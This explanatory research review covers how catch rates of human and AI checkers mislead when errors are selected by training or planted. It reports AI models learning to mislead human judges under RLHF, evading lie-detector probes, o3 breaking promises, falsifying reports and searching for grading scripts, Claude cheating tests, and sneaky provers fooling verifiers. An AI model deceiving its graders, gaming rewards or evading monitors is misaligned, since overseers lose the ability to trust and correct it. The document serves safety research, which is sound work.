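As a control, the team trained models on true correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

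Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger. That probe scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did no better than chance, even after the team had tuned it. The probe may pick up something like an intention to misbehave, which the RLHF-trained model may have lacked. A small model may also be unable to detect that its program is wrong. The good result on deliberately induced deception did not carry over to errors selected by training.

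### What the reward model could check

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a serious objection to the QuALITY results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The models scored a question, two answers and an argument, so they could not check the argument against the text. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs but does not comment on the omission.

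The model in training also had too little information. The code cut each passage from an average of around 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, to about 480. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by arguing better for a guess. When the researchers reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, which is close to the last column of the table above.

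They then repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave both Llama and the reward model the full passage, and had Llama reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

In a further run, they kept the newer model but left the information out again. The model learned little beyond guessing, yet its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing information explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it can't be the whole reason accuracy fell in the original run, though their summary suggests it is. The change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered.

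Wen's team replied in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. The first point reasonably describes some real supervision. But the human judges in their study had the passage, though only for three minutes, so the reward model was a weaker checker than the people it stood in for.

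The criticism makes the QuALITY figures a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It doesn't show that the effect goes away in a better set-up, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their improved model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would catch those errors. Accuracy can rise while the remaining errors get harder to catch, as the example with four kinds of error shows.

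The programming result seems more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward was also closer to what the human judges did, since both relied on a few simple tests. But the evidence comes from ten judges and one small model, too few to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

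### Training with a lie detector

Two studies from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, varied the quality of the checker. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a probe as a lie detector while preparing the training data. Each of about 65,000 examples contained background information for a chatbot, a user's question about it, one truthful reply and one that contradicted the information. Any reply the detector flagged went to a trusted labeller, who prefers the truth, and the rest went to a cheap labeller, who prefers a convincing lie. A fixed rule simulated the labellers, giving 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

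If the detector catches 70% of lies, a model that lied without regard to it would score 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points on average, compared with 1 point for telling the truth. Yet when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's replies were deceptive, so the model must have learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

One of these models was trained with a detector that caught 57% of the lies in the original data. After training, the model lied in 93% of its replies, and almost all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold. The 57% figure therefore far overstated the share of the model's lies that the detector caught. Many of the lies still scored well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms.

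The outcome also depended on how freely the model could experiment. These results come from an algorithm that lets the model generate its own replies during training and discover which ones earn a high score. With an algorithm that trained the model only on the existing pairs of replies, fewer than 25% of replies were deceptive at realistic detection rates.

The penalty for drifting mattered too. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of replies as undetected lies. At the weakest setting, the replies followed a stilted template beginning "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". This is a fairly clear case of over-optimisation, since the model had found a formula that scored well but wasn't much use.

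Training with a detector that caught more than about 90% of lies generally produced honest models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for much larger models, up to a version of Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters. The outcome was unclear in advance because larger models are easier for a probe to read, but a larger reward model may also learn the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies more accurately.

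With the detector set to catch 99% of lies during labelling, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 14% for the largest. These are shares of all replies, not of lies. To compare the models, the team also scored them all at one fixed threshold, different from the one used in training. Detected lies were generally rare at such settings, so the detector probably missed most of the deception that remained.

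Part of the improvement came from the models' starting point. Larger models were already more honest after an initial round of training on the labelled replies, and the penalty kept them close to that starting point.

The favourable trend depends on training the detector on data like the data it will check. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on matching data raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest replies from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen, another family of models. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7–14% of honest Llama replies and 43–67% of honest Qwen replies, Hollinsworth and colleagues report in their summary of the work. Sending that many honest replies to expensive labellers would defeat the purpose of using a detector.

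They also call the dataset somewhat contrived, because anyone who reads the background information can identify the lie. As in the earlier study, the labelling rule itself created the incentive to lie. The results therefore show what training does when lies are rewarded, but not how often that happens in practice.

### The case of AI safety research

Bowkis and colleagues apply the idea to a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. At each stage, people would combine the agents' findings into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be pursuing a hidden aim. The estimate involves judgements with no clear standard of correctness, such as how far results from a small model apply to a large one. Human reviewers make systematic mistakes in such judgements, so training agents on their approval would leave the errors reviewers tend to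 miss.

Some steps of the argument have more support than others. Human judgement of research is fallible, and Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the history of science, such as the long acceptance of an invisible "ether" that was supposed to carry light. Experiments in settings other than research have found that training on a flawed signal can make errors harder to catch. The programming experiment is the closest match because real people judged the results, while the lie detector studies used simulated labellers.

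Nobody has yet measured the same effect in research. It may be stronger there, because no failing test exposes a bad research judgement, or weaker, because reviewers have days instead of minutes and can ask for more experiments. Human researchers want approval too, so their errors should also drift towards what reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues claim that the pressure on AI agents is greater, which is plausible given how many outputs a training run can score. Both this claim and their suggestion that errors could get steadily harder to spot as training continues are inferences.

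Many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. So training leaves plenty of visible errors behind, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. But such figures can't measure how many errors go unnoticed, since someone has to notice an error to count it.

A direct test would have agents do research before and after training on reviewers' approval, and then have experts with much more time look for errors in both sets of work. If the argument is right, the original reviewers should have caught a smaller share of the errors in the later set.

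These concerns matter most where people find mistakes too late. In most fields, later work exposes errors that reviewers missed. But an overconfident safety estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the flaw.

### Models that try to please the grader

The selection described so far requires no understanding from the model, but a model could also learn during training that there is a grader, and that doing whatever the grader rewards is a good strategy across many tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend.

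The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with those preferences swapped. If the first copy then favours finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, the model is giving the grader more weight than the leadership. The documents described only what each side wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

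They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, which it then needs to finish the job. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap also grew in a second test, where the model could falsify reports.

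The pattern extended to matters of no moral importance, such as whether to follow the grader's or the users' preference on single quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The result comes from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed more about the model than the beliefs they were meant to change.

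Højmark and colleagues measured broken promises and coding style, not how many errors get past a checker, but their results suggest how a catch rate could become inaccurate even without further training. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader could start making different errors as soon as it learns that the grader has changed. Some versions of o3 looked for information about the grader, opening or searching for the grading script in up to a third of runs on some tests.

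Such errors would fall between those selected by training and those placed by an adversary, because the model would be choosing what passes, but to earn reward rather than to do damage. Experimenters have also rewarded models for fooling a checker on purpose, which shows more directly what a determined model can do.

### Why the old catch rate no longer applies

Suppose the manager measured the reviewer's catch rate at 82.5%, then trained the assistant against the reviewer with 1/β = 3. The reviewer now flags 5.9% of changes. The manager divides this by 0.825 and concludes that about 7.2% of changes are wrong, including 1.3% that the reviewer missed. The true figure for missed errors in the table is 4.3%, more than three times as high. Stronger training reduces the flags further, which looks reassuring, but it makes the estimate too low by a larger factor. With 1/β = 10, the manager would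 estimate that 0.04% of changes contain a missed error, when the real share is 1.6%.

The old rate would still hold if the reviewer caught every kind of error equally often and the assistant didn't learn to disguise its errors the way the model in the QuALITY experiment did with its arguments.

Otherwise the manager needs a new measurement on the trained assistant's own work, using a slower, more thorough check that the assistant hasn't trained against to establish which changes are wrong. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training, to find out whether the model has adapted to the monitor used in training. Updating the original checker may not be enough. When Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted their lie detector to the internal activity of the trained models, the measured rate of undetected deception stayed about the same. If the company resumes training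 with an improved reviewer, the new catch rate will also start to go out of date.

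## What planted errors show, and what they leave out

To measure the reviewer again, the manager has to know which changes are wrong without relying on the reviewer. Natural errors, which arise in ordinary work without anyone inserting them, don't come with a list of where they are. The manager's record leaves out the errors nobody noticed, so it overstates the catch rate. People who check their own work have the same problem. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, observes that people are proud of the errors they fix but have no idea how many remain, so they overrate their checking.

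Experimenters often plant errors in correct work so that they know what there is to find. They can then calculate the catch rate by dividing the number of errors caught by the number planted. But this rate depends on which errors they choose, and it can be well above or well below the rate for natural errors.

### Answer keys for natural errors

One alternative is to wait until natural errors come to light. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the projects accepted the code. The other half got past review and were reported and fixed later. The team traced each of these back to the change that introduced it, then asked AI agents to review the original changes without telling them that a bug existed.

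The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was added to the codebase, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards, counting only its top five comments. So the bugs that human reviewers miss also tend to be harder for the agent. Even the second group includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and the agent may well do even worse on bugs that nobody has noticed.

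The agents also did up to 25.5% worse on 800 further bugs from one company's private code, partly because more of those bugs require knowledge of the rest of the project.

An error that a person has caught may still be hard for a model to find. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to work in a particular project. Even the AI reviewers that wrote substantive comments recovered less than 4% of what human reviewers had caught. In one case, the AI reviewer praised the file for the thing that was wrong with it. Perhaps a reviewer can spot such errors only by knowing how the project works, as the human reviewers did.

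An answer key can also be biased towards the reviewer it is meant to test. OpenAI measured its code reviewer on issues that an earlier version of a strong reviewing model had found and people had then verified. This set favours errors that such models can find. Trębacz and colleagues point out that if the new reviewer reports an issue outside the set, the test can't show whether it is right.

Other keys come from automated tests, which may check for things nobody asked for. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) argues that if the written description leaves a value open and the tests require a specific one, a catch rate based on those tests measures the benchmark as much as the auditor. The same doubt applies to 32 of the 55 wrong Django patches in the study by Shen, Zhang and Wang.

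### Error seeding

Software engineers have planted errors since at least 1972, when a researcher named Mills proposed doing so to estimate how many bugs a program contains. One member of a team hides, or "seeds", known errors in the program and another looks for errors of any kind. If the second person finds s of the S seeded errors and n natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is

```
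n × S/s
```

This assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose the assistant has made 1,000 honest mistakes in the proportions used earlier, and the reviewer catches 825. The manager asks a programmer to plant 100 errors, but the programmer thinks only of wrong conditions and missing checks, and plants them in a ratio of five to three. The reviewer catches about 91 of them. The manager then estimates that there were 904 honest mistakes and that the reviewer missed 79, when it missed 175. If the programmer had planted 25 errors of each of the four kinds, the reviewer would have caught about 62, and the manager would have estimated that it missed almost 500 honest mistakes.

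The covariance formula also applies to this case. The planted errors are the other source, and the programmer's idea of a typical error determines the mix.

Engineers have found it hard to seed errors realistically. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, gather several reasons from earlier work. People who plant errors overlook some kinds that occur naturally, and they prefer errors that are simple to define and manage. They also have to deliberately make mistakes that programmers make without noticing. In practice, seeding has given good estimates of the number of easy errors that remain, but poor estimates of the number of difficult ones.

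Language models can now plant errors in large numbers, and the errors can look genuine. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators mistook 164 of 196 faulty programs written by a model (83.7%) for the work of real students. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students' own. But about two-thirds of the model's errors were faulty conditions or off-by-one mistakes at a boundary, while 28% of the real programs didn't fit any of the study's named categories. The annotators saw one program at a time, and no one can tell from a single program that the whole collection has the wrong mix of errors.

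### People and software on the same spreadsheets

Spreadsheets allow an unusually direct comparison between planted and natural errors. Aurigemma and Panko used 44 spreadsheets, with 97 errors in all, from a collection that business students had built from the same written problem. The problem had one correct solution, and an error anywhere would almost certainly have made the final figures wrong, so the researchers could find the natural errors without relying on an inspector to notice them.

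Other students each inspected one spreadsheet, without knowing whether it contained an error. They found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. In earlier experiments with planted errors, people typically found 50–80%, and Panko's later review gives an average of 60% over nine experiments. Whether the errors were planted therefore seems to have made little difference to the share that human inspectors found.

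Software did much worse on errors that had not been planted. Five students ran two programs that flag suspicious spreadsheet cells. The students knew where the errors were and judged whether each program had usefully flagged them, giving it the benefit of the doubt. The programs succeeded in five of 970 opportunities, about 0.5%. In an earlier study by Nixon and O'Hara, tools of this type had scored between 27% and 84% on 17 planted errors.

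The mix of errors probably explains this. Of the natural errors, 84% were planning errors, in which the author had the wrong idea before typing anything. The result is a well-formed formula that calculates the wrong thing, with nothing odd for a program to flag. Flagging software does better on errors that leave a trace in the cell. In a study by Anderson with 15 planted errors, tools caught a number stored as text 82% of the time, compared with 15% for people.

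People's catch rates differed less between planning errors and execution errors, in which the author had the right idea but entered it wrongly. They found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the execution errors, so changing the mix of the two would move their overall rate by at most 21 points.

This evidence doesn't establish that planted errors are a safe substitute whenever people do the checking. Anderson's participants caught between 2% and 58% of the planted errors, depending on the kind, and 37% on average. A different choice of errors could have given almost any average in that range. The similar figures of 56% and 60% also come from different people checking different spreadsheets, and the earlier results vary so widely that few findings would have contradicted them.

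In another study, Powell, Baker and Lawson examined 50 spreadsheets from real businesses, using automated tools first and human inspection for the remaining formulas. Human inspection accounted for only 17.8% of the errors found. That appears to favor the software, though the figure doesn't count errors that both the tools and the people missed. The inspectors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, whereas commercial inspections typically take 25 hours or more, and they hadn't asked the people who built the spreadsheets what they were for. Aurigemma and Panko suspect that many planning errors escaped both methods.

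### Errors from the checker's own list

Planted errors are especially easy to catch when they are faults that the checker's designers had in mind. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a text-to-SQL system that their own company develops. A user asks a question in plain language, and a language model (GPT-5.1 in this audit) writes a database query and explains the result. A confidence score then determines whether the system shows the answer, shows it with a warning, or withholds it. The score combines fixed rules, such as whether every table in the query exists, with a second model's judgment of the answer and a measure of whether five separate attempts agree.

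The researchers planted eight kinds of error from the score's checklist in correct answers, with 60 examples of each. Fixed (deterministic) rules checked for four of the kinds, and the judge model checked for the other four. The table also shows how often the score withheld the same answers before the researchers changed them.

| Kind of planted error | Withheld after planting | Withheld before planting | Newly withheld |
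|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds covered by fixed rules | 100% | 35–40% | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong time period | 90% | 42% | 32 of 35 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 75% | 38% | 26 of 37 |
| Reversed meaning, such as lowest for highest | 75% | 33% | 29 of 40 |
| Partial answer | 70% | 33% | 28 of 40 |

The score withheld so many correct answers that the first column of percentages overstates how well it detects planted errors. The last column is a fairer test because it covers only answers that the score had let through before the errors were planted. Among those answers, the rules still caught every planted error, and the judge-based checks led the score to withhold 115 of 152 answers, or 76%.

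The score did far worse on the model's own wrong answers. It withheld 43.7% of them, along with 35.7% of the correct ones. If it would have withheld 35.7% of the wrong answers anyway, for reasons unrelated to their errors, then it withheld only about 12% of the rest because of their errors, compared with 76% for the planted errors that depended on the judge. The same calculation gives about 11% on a second, easier set of questions, where it withheld 54.8% of wrong answers and 49.0% of correct ones. This correction is crude, since wrong answers may differ from correct ones in other ways, but the gap between planted errors and the model's own is too large for that to matter much.

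Some of the checks did give useful warnings. When the judge reported that an answer had misread the question, the answer was right only 32.5% of the time, compared with 72.9% overall. But each of these checks flagged at most 5.5% of answers. All the planted errors were of kinds the checklist covers, while most of the natural ones seem to have been of other kinds.

Venkat and Anjali give an example of an error that no item on the list would catch. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical, and the query counts the rows whose location column names that state. The table exists and the arithmetic is right, but the query returns 2 when the true answer is 213. It misses the other sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the site's code. Five attempts could easily all give the same wrong answer.

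The figures for natural errors are uncertain because the model that labelled the results judged about a tenth of the questions' reference answers to be wrong. When the researchers rebuilt the labelling system and applied it to the same answers, measured accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.6%. The exact figure of 43.7% therefore deserves little trust, but the conclusion that planted errors overstate real-world detection seems safe, at least for this checker.

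The planted errors in *Beyond Accuracy* were easy to catch for a different reason. Five AI overseers checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, and each wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement. For example, a user on a budget might get an expensive restaurant, with a customer's complaint about the price among the evidence. The overseers caught between 99.3% and 100% of these errors, depending on how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its work.

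The overseers also rejected many good recommendations. When the evidence didn't show which restaurant each review described, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed accounts. The most extreme overseer, a version of Qwen3, went from 58% to 96%. Such an overseer would catch a saboteur's errors about as often as planted ones, but only because it rejects almost everything.

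Planted errors aren't always easy to find. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 scientific papers, each with one deliberate error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best reviewer mentioned the error in 27% of cases. In some of the misses, the reviewer had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

### Flaws written to mislead a reader

In two experiments at OpenAI, people planted errors and tried to make them hard to find. The models are long out of date, but few later studies describe in as much detail how people planted the errors.

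Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to write critiques of summaries. Contractors wrote an honest summary of some aspect of a text, then a misleading one that was supposed to be clearly wrong but take a reader a long time to see through. The misleading summary might contradict something the text only implied, or leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook. The contractors also wrote down each intended flaw, which gave the researchers an answer key.

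Other contractors then listed everything they could find wrong with the summaries, with no time limit. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when given eight critiques from the model, with a standard error of about 5 points for each figure.

The paper doesn't give a comparable rate for honest summaries. Contractors found something to criticise in 54% of the model's own summaries when they worked alone and in 78% when the model helped them, but nobody knew how many of those summaries really had a flaw. The extra criticisms could also have been wrong, because people who read eight suggestions may accept a bad one. The team turned to the misleading summaries partly to settle that doubt, since the people who wrote them knew what was wrong with them and could judge each criticism. The 27% therefore shows that people often miss a flaw written to mislead them,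 but it doesn't show that they would have caught an honest mistake more often.

Even this key was incomplete. For every 100 misleading summaries, unaided contractors made about 18 valid criticisms that the author had not thought of. Authors who concentrate on one deliberate flaw can still make ordinary mistakes elsewhere.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries were asked for flaws that people would be slow to notice, but they weren't asked to test those flaws on the critique model. The rise from 27% to 45% therefore measures how much the model helps with flaws meant to get past human readers. If the writers had seen the model's critiques, they could also have looked for flaws that it missed, and the benefit might then have been smaller.

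### CriticGPT

In the second experiment, the people planting errors could test them against a checker. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and explained it as if they had caught it in a review. They then ran an AI critic on the code. The team asked them to insert a trickier bug if the critic caught the first one in all three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this rule, but reports that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and AI critics to find.

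For comparison, the team used natural bugs from ChatGPT answers that a contractor had given a low score and in which the contractor had pointed out a clear problem. McAleese and colleagues note that such bugs are typically easier for people to spot, because a person has already caught each one. The inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average.

This comparison can't show how planting an error affects how hard it is to catch. The inserted bugs tend to be harder because contractors replaced some that the critic caught every time, while the natural set leaves out every bug the original contractor missed.

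Human reviewers caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, even though contractors had screened many of the bugs against ChatGPT. The screening removed only bugs that ChatGPT caught every time, and it didn't account for what people would miss. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The team attributes most of their shortfall to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries.

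Most of CriticGPT's training used inserted bugs, and it adapted to them. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. According to an appendix, the basic version of CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Training on planted errors can therefore teach a model to miss the types of error that people seldom plant. Testing it on more errors planted by the same people would hardly reveal the problem, and could even show an improvement.

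McAleese and colleagues list a key limitation: the inserted bugs are "quite different" from the errors that language models naturally make. They suggest training models to insert more typical ones. The study of simulated student errors suggests that a model would have its own habits when inserting errors, although training it specifically for the task might help.

The paper also reports one of the few searches for natural errors that a human had definitely missed. The team ran CriticGPT on many of ChatGPT's training examples that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique,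 only 6% got a similarly low rating.

The 6% is a share of all the answers the second contractor rated, while the 24% is a share of only those CriticGPT had flagged. If CriticGPT flagged half of the answers, it exposed serious problems in 12% of all of them, twice what the second contractor found. If it flagged a quarter, the two rates would be equal. In either case, CriticGPT found real errors that a person had missed. But these figures don't give its catch rate, because nobody examined the answers it didn't flag.

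A smaller experiment in the same paper used difficult programming-contest problems, where tests determine whether a solution is correct. The team had ChatGPT attempt each problem many times, then paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was which and couldn't run the code. They did worse on harder problems, and critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic made no significant difference. The errors came from problems at the edge of ChatGPT's ability, where it needed many attempts to get a correct solution. Nobody had planted them or wanted to mislead anyone, yet a critic that used much less computation couldn't find what was wrong.

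### How hard the planter looks

The one-in-three rule is a fairly mild form of selection. If the critic has an independent chance c of catching a bug on each attempt, the bug satisfies the rule with probability 1 − c³. A bug that the critic catches 80% of the time therefore has about a 49% chance of satisfying it.

The effect on the invented example is easy to work out. If contractors think of errors in the same proportions as honest mistakes and discard those that break the rule, then a share proportional to pᵢ(1 − cᵢ³) remains of each kind. The catch rate on the planted errors is

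```
Σ pᵢ(1 − cᵢ³)cᵢ / Σ pᵢ(1 − cᵢ³) = 0.242 / 0.355 ≈ 0.68
```

The catch rate on honest mistakes was 82.5%, and an adversary that knew all four rates could push it down to 10%. Strictly enforcing the rule would lower it only about a fifth as far. If the reviewer had to miss the error in all three attempts, the proportions would be the same as among honest mistakes that survive three rounds of review, and the catch rate would be about 22%, as in the earlier table. The same contractors with the same access to the reviewer could therefore report a catch rate of 68% or 22%, depending on which errors they agreed to keep.

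It also matters which checker the contractors looked at. OpenAI replaced their critic twice during the project, and many of the bugs were therefore a challenge to ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT, not to the final version. An error that defeats one checker may be easy for another to catch. McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise code that a contractor had tampered with. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught about 54% of the bugs.

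Reviewers have changed a great deal since CriticGPT, which saw one short block of code and no other files. Its successor at OpenAI can search the whole project and run code, and Trębacz and colleagues found that this helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. They say CriticGPT influenced their methods but is unsuitable for practical use. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best agent's catch rate for natural bugs rose from 47.7% to 71.9% within five months in 2026. A set of bugs that contractors screened against a model from 2024 would be a poor measure of how often such an agent misses bugs that a present-day adversary might write.

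These agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code. Some believed misleading descriptions or comments, and even Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps. Someone planting errors would probably keep inserting wrong conditions unless they had read the study and knew to target these weaknesses.

Planting an error doesn't make it adversarial. The planted restaurant and database errors suited the checkers well, while the critics were little help with the natural errors in the contest. The manager can learn about adversarially placed errors from a planted one to the extent that the planter looked at this particular checker and kept the error because the checker was likely to miss it. Looking at the checker is not enough on its own, since Venkat and Anjali knew their score in detail but used that knowledge to test each of its checks.

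To learn about sabotage, the manager would need errors planted by people or models that have as much information about the reviewer as the assistant does, benefit when the reviewer fails, and are free to choose where the errors go. Contractors can try only a handful of bugs an hour, while models that search for errors the reviewer misses can try thousands.

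## Training a checker against a model rewarded for fooling it

The manager could train a copy of the assistant to write faulty changes that the reviewer accepts, train the reviewer to catch them, and repeat. The manager would then measure the catch rate on errors that a model chose because the reviewer tends to miss them. Researchers have mostly tried this on mathematics problems, where an answer key shows which solutions are wrong.

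### Provers and verifiers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up this kind of training as a game between two models. A prover sends a message in support of an answer, and a verifier decides whether to accept the answer. The verifier is rewarded for correct decisions, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts. In later versions, the prover has two roles. It tries to convince the verifier of correct answers in the helpful role and of wrong answers in the sneaky role, and the verifier trains on solutions from both.

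The idea comes from complexity theory, which studies what a weak but trustworthy verifier can learn from a powerful prover that may be lying. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every correct answer. It is sound if no prover can convince it of a wrong one. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but not complete.

Soundness means a catch rate of 100% on every kind of error, so the mix of errors doesn't matter. Completeness is less strict than a false alarm rate of zero, because a complete verifier may reject a correct answer with a poor explanation.

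The order in which the players commit to a strategy matters, because a prover that commits first can do best by sending nothing useful. Suppose the right answer is yes half the time. If the prover sends a valid proof when the answer is yes and can't produce one when the answer is no, the verifier learns to tell the two cases apart. The prover's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to yes, so it is large when the verifier is confident the answer is no and infinite when the verifier is certain. If the prover instead sends the same empty message every time, the verifier can do no better than give yes a probability of one half, and the prover's penalty is only log 2, or about 0.69.

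If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule such as accepting only valid proofs. The prover's best response is then to send a valid proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, the game's equilibria (outcomes that no player has a reason to depart from) are exactly those in which the verifier is complete and sound. A verifier that saw the problem first could pick the right answer without learning to check anything. If both players choose at once, the game still has an equilibrium in which the verifier is complete and sound, but it also has one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

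With an ordinary catch rate, the errors come first and the company tunes the reviewer to them, so the rate doesn't measure how an author would respond to the finished reviewer.

Anil and colleagues tested the game with small neural networks. In one task, the verifier had to determine the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image, but it could process only part of the image and needed the prover to point to the right place. After training, the team froze the verifier and kept improving the prover. A verifier trained in the game still rejected every false claim, and it rejected about 99% when the team optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated rejected none, though it accepted all the true ones. (The tables label these figures precision, but precision can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim. The captions also use the term specificity,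 which is the catch rate on false claims.)

### Alternating rounds on school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, played the game at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family, using grade-school word problems. One model played both provers, with different instructions for each. In the sneaky role, it was told to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer and not to point out the flaw. The verifier was far smaller than the prover, and in the main run it was trained with a thousandth as much computation.

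In each round, the team first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct, convincing solutions in the helpful role and wrong, convincing ones in the sneaky role. They reset both models to their starting points before the next round, so only the mix of solutions used to train the verifier changed.

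The invented example shows why this could help more than training on another year of honest mistakes. A sneaky assistant would drift towards cross-file errors, which the reviewer catches 10% of the time. Suppose training on them raises that rate to 80%. The catch rate on honest mistakes rises only 3.5 points, to 86%, because few of them are cross-file errors. But the lowest catch rate an adversary can reach rises from 10% to 60%, the rate for timing errors. The next round would concentrate on those.

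The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions as the rounds went on. This might have been a side effect of sharing its weights with the helpful prover, so the team trained separate attackers against verifiers from each round, using three rewards. Two rewarded solutions for being both wrong and convincing, and the third rewarded a high score from the verifier regardless of correctness. For the first two, the team counted an attack as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the third, the threshold was fewer than 20% correct solutions.

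When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack succeeded after the first round within 8,000 training steps. When it was a thousandth of the size, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

Larger verifiers weren't always better, since one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a company that uses the same model to write and review code, as OpenAI does, may gain less from this kind of training.

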